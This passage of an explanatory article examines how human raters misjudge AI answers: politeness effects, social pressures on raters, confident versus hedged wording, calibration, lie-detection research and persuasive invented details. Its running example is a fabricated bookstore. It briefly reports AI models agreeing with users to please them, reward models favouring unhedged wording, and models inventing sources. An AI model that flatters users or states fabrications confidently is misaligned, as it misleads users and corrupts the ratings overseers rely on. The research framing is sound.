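If people flatter human interviewers, they might also flatter a computer that asks them to rate it. Clifford Nass and colleagues tested this at Stanford in an experiment published in 1994. A computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test and then praised its own teaching. Students rated the sessions on 21 adjectives such as "helpful" and "accurate", either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment from the original scripts.

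| | Participants | Average rating, same computer | Average rating, different computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar's replication | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Heyselaar's explanation is that people are polite to machines only while the technology is new. The replication did not test this, because it used only one kind of machine. The original study had ten people per group, so it could easily have overestimated the effect. Heyselaar also points out that participants today may assume that all computers are connected, and so might have been equally polite on both computers. An earlier study, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, also found no politeness. Its 25 participants reported fewer likes and more dislikes about handheld computers and a smartphone when the device was present.

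*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still apply social rules to chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give more social cues. Nobody seems to have tested this on ratings, though the experiment would be simple. A company could randomly assign users to rate answers with a thumbs-up button inside the chat or a form on another website, then compare the ratings. The button corresponds to the same computer, and the form to the one next door.

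### What looks good on an accuracy form

The claim that social desirability distorts accuracy ratings is mostly inferred from surveys. Direct tests in annotation work have mainly looked at models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), for example, examines whether language models used as annotators give socially preferred labels for hate speech and political stance. Human raters can try to look good in at least four ways, but little is known about how often they do.

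Raters can claim to have checked an answer when they haven't. The rater instructions in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) make searching optional, but allow raters to call a sentence factual only if they can find sources for all its claims. A rater who marks a sentence as factual without searching therefore implies that they found sources.

Raters can also avoid admitting ignorance, sometimes because the form gives them no good way to do so. The same instructions offer "unable to decide" only for sentences that contain no claims, so a rater who searches and finds nothing has to treat the sentence as not factual. That is correct for Storyhouse, but it would be wrong for a real shop with no website.

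A third way is to give the verdict the developer seems to expect, much as a model can learn to agree with its user. This could bias ratings in either direction. A rater who thinks the developer wants its model to do well may overlook errors, while one hired to find mistakes may report too many.

Finally, raters can protect their approval scores by agreeing with other raters. Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk record the share of a worker's tasks that requesters have accepted, and requesters can limit new tasks to workers above a certain score. Suppose a developer rejects any rating that two other raters contradict, and each of those two has a 70% chance of approving the Storyhouse answer. A rater who has discovered that the shop is fake has a 49% chance of having her rating rejected if she says so (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 9% if she approves the answer (0.3 × 0.3). A few honest ratings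 like this could lose her future work, unless the developer pays by a rule that makes honest reporting worthwhile.

### Who opens a search page

Asking people whether they check chatbot answers can produce the same bias. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked 1,000 American chatbot users this question, and some may have overstated how often they check. Browser logs are better evidence, and *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used them partly because participants might not disclose every source they had consulted.

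The 199 participants, recruited through Prolific, answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer in front of them. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three, and participants earned £0.10 for each correct answer on top of their hourly pay. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. 82 people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people opened such a page, but people with high trust in chatbots were much less likely to open one.

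These people were answering questions for themselves, not rating a model, but they came from a platform that also supplies raters. They knew the extension was recording them, which may have encouraged searching, and they could delete pages from the log, which would make searching look rarer. If raters behave similarly, a developer who averages their ratings is combining the judgments of people who habitually check with those of people who never do.

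Opening ordinary web pages did not make participants more accurate, although consulting another AI tool did. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results were misleading, so this is weak evidence about easier facts.

The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and friendly phrases. After adjustment for other factors, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer, but it did not clearly lower their accuracy. Participants earned money for being right and had little reason to flatter the chatbot, so misplaced trust is a more likely explanation than politeness.

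### How well the remedies are supported

A "could not verify" option gives raters an honest alternative to guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the answers dramatically. This shows that people use the option, but not that the remaining answers are more accurate.

The option also has to be safe to choose. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a form with a label for insufficient information, which a verdict backed by evidence overrides, so a rater who finds nothing can't outvote one who finds a source. To stop raters from using such an option as a shortcut, a developer could require them to document what went wrong, as *GISA* (2026) did when annotators skipped a question. Neither project compared its form with one that lacked the option. A rater who sincerely overrates his knowledge also would not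 choose it.

Requiring workers to supply a source makes it harder for them to pretend they checked a statement. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), crowd workers who judged politicians' statements could not continue until they had supplied a web address from the task's own search engine. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) also required an address and logged every action. Both studies asked all workers for a source, so they can't show how much the requirement improved the judgements. Workers can also meet the requirement with little effort. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) found that up to about 40% of workers in a batch chose the first search result, although that result may sometimes have been the best.

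People who actually check sources can still accept a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes 11 cases in which people gave the right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of these. In another 4 cases, people checked sources and still agreed with a wrong answer. The numbers are small, and people chose when to check.

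A stricter proof is to record the passage that supports each verdict, as annotators did in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. When two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, all the labels agreed on 94% of them. The new annotators were given the original passages, so this shows that the passages supported the labels, not that an independent search would have led to the same result. The work cost about $7.50 per claim, or $75 for an answer with ten claims.

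Paulhus's experiment comparing public and anonymous answers supports keeping raters anonymous to the requester, but the answers were about personality. Anonymity should reduce impression management more than self-deception. Many raters already work under an ID number instead of a name, but this doesn't protect them if the requester can still reject their work. To remove that pressure, the platform would have to hide which rater gave which verdict, and the developer could then no longer trace careless ratings to individual raters.

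## How confident wording changes judgements of accuracy

A careful rater under no pressure can still misjudge an answer because of how sure it sounds. In the founding experiment on this effect in language models, by Hosking and colleagues, raters missed most of the factual errors in ordinary answers. The experiment also measured how much raters missed when a model wrote more cautiously or more assertively.

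### The same tasks in different tones

The researchers asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They began some requests with an instruction that the raters never saw. The authoritative instruction was "Respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic." The cautious instruction was to give a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response, as if the model did not know the topic. Two others were to use simple language and to use complex language. The remaining requests had no added instruction.

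This produced 1,500 answers. One group of raters marked errors, a second gave overall quality scores, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity. The third group's scores confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended. Changing the tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of answers in which raters marked the error, and the second is the percentage in which the researchers did.

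| Error | No instruction | Cautious | Authoritative | Simple language | Complex language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually incorrect | 4.3 / 20.3 | 7.1 / 12.5 | 2.2 / 24.6 | 5.1 / 25.0 | 4.4 / 18.6 |
| Misrepresents the request | 5.0 / 15.2 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 4.1 / 16.7 | 2.4 / 10.2 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.2 / 1.7 | 2.7 / 2.1 | 0.3 / 1.8 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.0 |
| Irrelevant | 6.3 / 10.2 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 3.9 / 5.3 | 4.1 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 3.4 |
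| Wrong format | 3.2 / 0.0 | 9.0 / 4.2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 2.9 / 3.3 | 3.7 / 3.4 |
| Repetitive | 3.2 / 5.1 | 2.3 / 4.2 | 1.2 / 10.5 | 0.3 / 1.7 | 3.2 / 15.2 |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones, but raters marked errors less than a third as often in the authoritative answers. The raters' error rate was about 57% of the researchers' for cautious answers, 21% for answers with no instruction and 9% for authoritative ones. The ratios for simple and complex language were 20% and 24%, so difficult vocabulary seems to matter much less than tone.

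The figures for misrepresenting the request follow the same pattern, with ratios of 58%, 33% and 13%. More surprisingly, raters marked repetition in 1.2% of the authoritative answers, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. Difficulty in checking facts can't explain that gap, because anyone can spot repetition without looking anything up. However, the gap is based on only about six answers.

### Why the ratios are only a rough guide

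The ratio of the two rates would equal the detection rate only if raters never marked a right answer as wrong. With e, d and f again standing for the true error rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, dividing the rated error rate by e gives

ratio = d + f × (1 − e) / e

False alarms therefore inflate the ratio, especially where true errors are rare. Each percentage point of false alarms adds 7 points to the ratio for cautious answers and about 3 for authoritative ones. The next table shows what the detection rates would be if raters had marked 2% of the correct answers in every tone as wrong.

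| | Cautious | No instruction | Authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate with no false alarms | 57% | 21% | 9% |
| Detection rate with 2% false alarms | 43% | 13% | 3% |

The false-alarm rate may also have depended on the tone. Suppose raters caught 9% of the wrong answers in both tones, but wrongly marked 7% of the right answers when the tone was cautious and none when it was authoritative. They would then have marked about 7% of the cautious answers and 2% of the authoritative ones, which matches the published rates. In that case, the cautious tone made raters more suspicious but no better at finding errors. We can't tell from the published rates which explanation is right. Either way, a developer who relied on the raters would have concluded that the authoritative answers were more accurate.

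The researchers' own percentages come from few answers. With refusals left out, they correspond to 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for authoritative answers is much too large to be due to chance, though it still depends on the researchers' own judgement.

Combining several raters' marks may also make individual raters look worse at spotting errors than they were. In an earlier experiment in the same study, four raters judged each answer and the majority verdict was used, so an error that only one of them noticed was not counted. The experiment on tone used a similar procedure.

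The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. With the cautious instruction, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given this instruction offered to explain ordinary gin instead. A cleaner test would therefore take one answer and change only the phrases that express confidence.

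All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and repeats of the study with current models are hard to find. Raters could now depend more on tone, because newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, or less, because people have had three more years to learn that a fluent answer can be false.

### The halo effect

Raters may also have marked the cautious answers down because they disliked them in general, a halo effect in which an overall impression affects the ratings of separate qualities. They marked more contradictions, irrelevance, wrong formats and factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without an instruction. Raters marked wrong format in 9.0% of the cautious answers, compared with the researchers' 4.2%, so some of the raters' marks were probably mistaken.

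Hosking and colleagues found more direct evidence of a halo effect in their earlier experiment, in which raters judged 900 texts by four models and human writers. In some pairs, one answer was the same model's reply to an unrelated request. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its facts are no less accurate than those in the model's other answers. Under the form's instructions, correct but irrelevant information should pass the factual check.

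Raters still marked the mismatched answers more often as both factually incorrect and self-contradictory, which were separate labels. They did not mark them more often for repetition or refusal, so the bad impression affected only some of their judgements. Inattention is an unlikely cause, because raters scored the mismatched answer lower than its partner over 97% of the time. A few raters may have misread the instruction and counted a reply that didn't fit the question as a factual error.

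The researchers also estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it much less. This may be partly because refusals are easy to see. On an agreement index where 1 is perfect, raters reached 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

Raters who filled in the list of errors also gave overall quality scores that matched the marked errors more closely than the scores of raters who were only asked how good the answer was. A checklist can therefore make people give more weight to the errors they notice, but not to the ones they miss.

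### Sounding sure and seeming good

In the experiment on tone, the correlation across all answers was 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, and 0.53 between complexity and quality, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Separate groups of raters scored tone and quality, so no rater's score for tone could directly influence their score for quality.

The first correlation probably overstates the effect of sounding sure. Raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, under the label "persuasiveness". A well-argued answer can be persuasive without sounding certain, and it also deserves a high quality score. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the influence could run in either direction, since raters may perceive an answer as assertive because it is good.

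The results from the hidden instructions are better evidence that tone affects quality scores. Authoritative answers scored slightly higher than answers written without an instruction, and cautious answers scored lowest. The cautious answers partly deserved their lower scores, since a cautious model that explains the wrong drink is less useful.

A model can score well without sounding certain. Command 52B, a commercial model from Cohere, was less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 at the same level of quality. Llama 2 had been trained on human ratings (RLHF), but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell whether that training made it more assertive.

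### Plain statements count as confident ones

Fabricated details usually appear in plain sentences, without phrases such as "I'm certain". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people respond to plain, confident and hesitant wording when they have little other information. They showed 25 Americans 106 questions about little-known capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an imaginary AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", with the city itself left out. Participants chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later.

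Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the answer sounded certain, and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when it sounded unsure. They also relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. People apparently assume an answer is certain if it expresses no doubt. The description of Storyhouse, the invented Hong Kong bookstore, would therefore seem more credible even though it doesn't claim to be certain.

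The same researchers looked for a similar pattern in four collections of preference data, in which each pair has a chosen answer and a rejected one. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in the chosen answers (2.72% against 2.95%). In direct comparisons, hesitant answers won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers with expressions of certainty.

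The data therefore show a bias against expressions of doubt but no preference for words like "certainly". The bias is small, and some of it may be justified. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, the hesitant answers were right 32% of the time and the confident ones 53%. If hesitant answers in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters had a good reason to reject some of them. Nobody checked the accuracy of the answers in the preference data, so we don't know how much of the bias is unfair.

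A reward model trained on such data showed the bias much more strongly. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hesitant ones. The gaps may be smaller on complete answers, because the openings contained no answer and so were unlike anything a reward model normally scores.

### What people learn from an explanation

People could judge Marvin's opening words only by their tone. A full explanation might help them recognise a wrong answer even if it is worded confidently. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) with 301 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

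The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which the participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

AUC measures how well each set of confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

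| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence scores helped identify wrong answers, but people reading the explanations got very little of that information. Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap.

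They also found a calibration gap. People's estimates of whether an answer was right had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence. To measure this error, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by its size. Suppose people give 60 answers a 90% probability of being right, and 60% of those are right. They give another 40 answers a probability of 50%, and half of those are right. The error is 30 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the weighted average is 18 points. On the multiple-choice questions, people's error came mainly from trusting the answers too much.

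The choice of questions probably enlarged the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions so that each model's confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who reasonably expected a chatbot to do better would look overconfident in the model. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't depend on how much people trust the model overall.

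### Longer answers seem more accurate

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their replies with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the replies. The median length, depending on the model, was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave the answer and the level of confidence but no reasons.

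People's estimates of accuracy closely followed the confidence stated in the answer. Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

In a related result, Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. But raters marked more factual errors in both short and long answers than in those of medium length. This does not contradict the other result, because long answers have more room for errors. At a given level of accuracy, the mere presence of an explanation may make a claim more believable.

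### What hedging does

Hedges are phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" that signal doubt. If a model's hedges matched its internal confidence, raters could use them to decide where to look for errors. To test this, Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the cases in their data where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low internal probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than estimates based on the models' usual explanations.

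The matched wording did not help participants choose the right option themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually didn't know what to replace it with. This matters less for raters, who only have to recognise that an answer is wrong.

Hedges can help even when they appear at random. In *I’m Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time, and they could use any other source. For one group, half of the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate which answers were right.

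First-person hedges made participants less confident in the AI, less likely to agree with it and more accurate. The impersonal versions had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. The rise in accuracy is informative, because general suspicion could not have caused it. With yes-or-no questions and an AI that is right half the time,

accuracy = ½ × (agreement with right answers) + ½ × (1 − agreement with wrong answers)

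Accuracy rose, so hedges must have lowered agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. The researchers' exploratory analysis also suggests that participants relied less on wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Reliance probably fell because doubt led people to think harder or consult other sources. Hedges might have the same effect on raters, but only if raters have the time and means to check.

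How a system displays doubt also affects how people judge its answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with a language model more often when the display showed uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words). They were also more confident in their own answers than people who saw uncertainty for whole relations between things. A very detailed display of doubt, though meant to make people careful, can apparently reassure them.

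Asking raters how sure they are would not reliably reveal which of their verdicts are wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with the help of retrieved passages, a model's explanations or both. Their average confidence was above 60% even when their judgements were wrong. The time they spent on a claim had almost no relationship with whether they judged it correctly.

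### Why people trust confident sources

People also favour confident human advisers. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate, reasonably well-calibrated probabilities, while the other gave extreme, overconfident ones. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

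The students also believed that the more confident adviser knew more and had been right more often about which stocks would rise. The study calls this the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that treats confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy. It changes what people believe about the adviser's record, which makes it different from liking a confident manner. A rater who uses this rule can sincerely mark an assertive answer as accurate.

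The rule makes some sense in ordinary conversation. *Speaker trustworthiness*, by Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), reviews the argument that confidence works as a commitment. A speaker who says "I'm certain" is easier to believe but loses more credibility if the claim proves false. People who care about their reputation therefore have a reason to sound certain only when they have good evidence. Listeners can use confidence as a sign of good evidence without checking every claim, provided that errors come to light often enough for false confidence to damage a speaker's credibility.

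A confident witness can lose more credibility than an unconfident one when both turn out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, gave people testimony from two imaginary witnesses, one confident and one unconfident. In an experiment described by The Psychologist, the testimony concerned a car accident, and people at first found the confident witness more credible. Once they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the unconfident witness seemed more credible.

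Work by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney supports the same account. People assume that confidence is a valid sign of accuracy when they know nothing else about a witness, but they drop this assumption once they learn how well the witness's confidence has matched the facts. Pozzi and Mazzarella found that a speaker who was confident but wrong regained trust if strong evidence had supported the claim, and that a speaker who was confident and right lost trust if the evidence was weak.

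Raters rarely get the information that would make them revise their trust in this way. They often don't know which model wrote an answer, and usually nobody tells them later which answers were false. They also can't see what evidence the model had. If raters catch an invented detail in an authoritative-sounding answer, they may well become more critical of the rest of it, but otherwise they have no reason to change their minds.

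### Learning from a confident model's mistakes

Feedback can teach people how well a model's wording indicates whether its answer is right. Zhou and colleagues had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds with Marvin and told them the result of their choice after each round. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. For one group, Marvin sounded sure only when its answer was right and unsure only when it was wrong. This group made the right choice 97% of the time.

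For another group, Marvin sounded sure about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Only 66% of his confident answers in those rounds were right, but participants relied on 81% of them. They made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% later, when his wording matched his accuracy. For a third group, Marvin sounded unsure about five right answers in the early rounds. This group made the right choice less often at first, 66% of the time, but reached 98% later.

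Overconfidence thus did more lasting damage than excessive doubt. People exposed to it also became slightly more willing to rely on Marvin's hesitant answers, all of which were wrong, as though they had begun to disregard his wording in general. The percentages probably overstate how well participants did, because the researchers removed the worst-performing 20% to exclude people who weren't trying.

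### When confident wording is a fair guide

Confident wording is useful evidence of accuracy only if right answers sound confident more often than wrong ones do. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones sound confident. It then gives 78 confident answers, of which 72 (92%) are right, and 22 hesitant ones, of which 8 (36%) are right. A reader who can't check the answers would be right to trust the confident ones more. If 90% of the wrong answers also sounded confident, 80% of both the confident and the hesitant answers would be right, so the wording would carry no information about accuracy.

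Real models have fallen between these cases. In tests of nine models by Zhou and colleagues, about 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hesitant ones 32%. A rater who approved every confident answer and rejected every hesitant one would have had a detection rate of about 50% and a false-alarm rate of about 30%. Rejecting the same number of answers at random would have given about 41% for both. Following the wording would have been better than rejecting at random, but the rater would still have approved half of the wrong answers.

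Other studies suggest that a model's wording is a weak guide to its certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* had GPT-4 models judge political statements and compared the wording of their explanations with their internal certainty. The two were only weakly related, and the explanations sounded far too sure when internal certainty was low. Hedges can mislead too. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found about twice as many markers of "performed" hesitancy (hesitation for show) in text by language models as in text by human experts or non-experts.

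Relying on a source's confidence is reasonable when that confidence has matched its accuracy on similar past questions and checking would be more trouble than a mistake. For example, a traveller choosing between two lunch recommendations can reasonably pick the one a chatbot sounds surer about if the chatbot has a good record on restaurants. Relying on confidence is a mistake when the source has no known record or sounds equally sure about everything.

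Relying on tone is also a mistake when a developer wants accuracy ratings to be an independent check. Suppose a developer uses ratings to find out whether a model's confident wording can be trusted. The model is right in 80% of its assertive answers and 80% of its hesitant ones, so its wording doesn't predict accuracy. Raters swayed by tone might approve 95% of the assertive answers and 50% of the hesitant ones. The developer would then see a strong link between confidence and accuracy that the raters had created.

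## How raters judge details they cannot verify

Suppose the answer about Storyhouse, the invented Hong Kong bookstore, contains this sentence: "A 2019 survey by the retail analyst Margaret Lau found that 62% of Storyhouse's customers came for its novels (*Journal of Asian Bookselling*, vol. 14)." The model made up the analyst, the date, the percentage and the journal. People usually read plain wording like this as certain, so any doubt has to come from the details.

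### What a rater can do with an invented sentence

A rater can try to remember whether the sentence is true. Someone who has sold books in Hong Kong may know that no such shop exists. Almost everyone else will remember nothing about it, which is weak evidence that the sentence is false, because most true facts about small shops are unfamiliar to them too.

A rater who cannot verify a detail can ask whether it is plausible. A survey result of 140% would fail this test, but 62% is believable, and a trade journal might well print such a survey. Plausibility is least useful when a false answer has the same form as the true one. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, gives the example of Sydney as the capital of Australia, which fits the question as well as Canberra does. Marín tested software instead of people, using 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.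 A program trained to judge whether one text follows from another tended to score the false answers higher, with an AUC of 0.31, which is worse than guessing. The true answers in this collection tend to be longer and more hedged, and the program apparently gave higher scores to short, direct ones.

Errors are easier to find when they contradict something the rater can see. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a language model's feedback on an exam question mentioned birds and fish, although the question was about a table of dog and cat owners. The Storyhouse sentence doesn't contradict anything else in the answer, and the rater has no table to check it against.

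The rater can also judge the style, but models write fluently about both real and invented things. She can search for the journal, which would probably be enough to make her doubt the sentence. Or she can let the sentence pass, which takes no effort and, on many forms, only means leaving a box empty.

### The chance of catching an invented detail

Let c be the chance that a rater checks a particular invented detail, s the chance that a check exposes it, and n the chance that she notices the invention if she doesn't check. The detection rate for that kind of detail is then

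d = c × s + (1 − c) × n

The next table uses made-up numbers to apply the formula to clumsy fabrications, which look odd to most readers, and convincing ones, which look like any true sentence.

| | Clumsy | Convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of checking (c) | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that a check succeeds (s) | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of noticing without a check (n) | 50% | 5% |
| Detection rate (d) | 68% | 20% |

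Raters are less likely to check convincing fabrications because many people check only what looks wrong. Checks still account for 16 percentage points of the 20% detection rate for these fabrications. Doubling the chance of checking would raise the rate to 35%, while doubling the chance of noticing would raise it only to 24%.

Raters who check only a few details are less likely to catch an invented one in a long answer. If an answer contains ten details, one of them invented, and the rater looks up two at random, she has a 20% chance of checking the invented one.

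Checking an answer with a second model can also fail, because that model may repeat the first one's mistake. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) found that fact-checking was the most common use of language models that learners reported, mentioned by 301 of them. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, however, people who consulted another AI tool did become more accurate.

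The same formula gives the false-alarm rate if s is the chance that a check wrongly discredits a true detail and n is the chance that a true detail merely looks wrong. A rater who becomes more suspicious of everything raises both rates.

### Spotting lies without checking

Psychologists have long tested how well people can tell true statements from false ones when they can't look anything up, mostly by asking them to spot lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or special aids and had never met the speakers. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

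People judging whether statements were lies recognised 47% of the lies and wrongly called 39% of the true statements lies. If raters with the same rates judged 1,000 AI answers, 200 of them wrong, they would flag 94 of the wrong answers and 312 of the correct ones as wrong. More than three quarters of the answers they flagged would be correct.

The judges also tended to believe the statements, calling about 57% of them true although usually only half were. Bond and DePaulo argue that people accept most statements at face value and hesitate to call something a lie because that would mean calling the speaker a liar. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to reject more true statements. The studies therefore differed more in how suspicious the judges were than in how well they could tell lies from truths.

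Hiring people with a talent for spotting lies would probably not help much. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes the same two researchers' analysis of individual judges. The best scored about 75%, no higher than the best score guessing alone could have produced. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

### What carries over to a machine

The 54% figure is a poor predictor of raters' accuracy. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) describes a typical experiment as one in which students lie or tell the truth about their own attitudes or about events they have witnessed. A stranger can't know about either, but a rater may know something about an answer's subject.

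A chatbot's answers also lack many of the signs people look for in a liar, such as nervousness. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, which raters cannot observe in a chatbot. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* reports that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A model that writes clear, well-organised prose seldom seems incompetent, so its inventions may arouse less suspicion than a nervous person's lies.

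The findings on written statements are more relevant. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people who read transcripts detected lies about as accurately as people who heard the speaker or watched video with sound, and more accurately than people who watched silent video. Being unable to hear or see the speaker therefore doesn't seem to make readers much worse at detecting lies.

People's tendency to believe what they are told probably also applies to AI answers, though perhaps more weakly. A language model can produce a false sentence without intending to deceive, so a rater can mark it wrong without accusing anyone of lying. If people believe others partly because they are reluctant to make that accusation, raters should find it easier to reject a model's claim than a person's.

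### Why details persuade

The details in the Storyhouse sentence may make it more believable. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) gave participants summaries of court cases with conflicting witnesses. The amount of detail in the testimony influenced which witnesses participants believed, and some participants inferred that a more detailed witness had a better memory of the offender.

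Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a second study, in which students read about a crime in a store. The defence witness said that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". When the prosecution witness admitted that she couldn't remember the items, 47% of the students voted guilty if the defence witness was vague, but only 6% did if she named the items. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the extra detail had no significant effect.

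Raters sometimes face a choice like the one in the version of the experiment where detail mattered. One answer cites a survey, a percentage and a journal, and the other says that the model can't find a shop of that name. The rater may conclude that the first model knows more, just as the students apparently concluded that the first witness remembered more. But the evidence is mixed. Bell notes that four later studies found no significant effect of minor details on how honest people seemed.

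Even for human witnesses, it may be wrong to infer accuracy from detail. Bell cites an experiment in which people who correctly identified the culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately. The inference is weaker for a language model, because writing "62%" takes no more knowledge than writing "most". Each extra detail is also another claim that could be false. If four independent details each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 66%.

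References can be persuasive in the same way. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites research in which people tended to trust answers with references, even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Trust usually fell once people checked the references and found them inaccurate. A made-up citation is therefore more likely to help an answer when raters don't look it up.

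*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes a fluency-truth effect, in which clearly written information feels more truthful. People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Raters who rank several answers to one request could see the same fabricated detail two or three times and take the repetition for confirmation, even though all the answers came from the same model.

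### Counting the details that could be checked

Some psychologists who study interviews with suspects use the verifiability approach, which assumes that liars want to sound detailed but avoid details that could expose them. The interviewer counts the details that somebody could check, such as a card payment or a meeting with a named person, and treats a low count as a possible sign of lying.

This method is unlikely to work on model answers. Unless a model is evading detection, nothing leads it to leave out checkable details, and the Storyhouse sentence is full of them. An investigator who relied on the number of such details would find that sentence more credible than a true but vague remark about a popular local bookshop.

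Raters can still look up checkable details. An invented journal is easier to expose than a vague claim because raters can search for it. In the formula, such details raise s, the chance that a check succeeds, but they may lower c if they make the answer look so well researched that nobody checks it.

### Experiments with errors made by models

People catch most errors when they have seen what a sentence describes. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 27 people viewed images for six seconds each and, after each one, read a sentence that a model had written about it. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error. Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly and caught between 86% and 91% of the errors, depending on the type of error. These figures imply that they wrongly rejected about a fifth of the accurate sentences.

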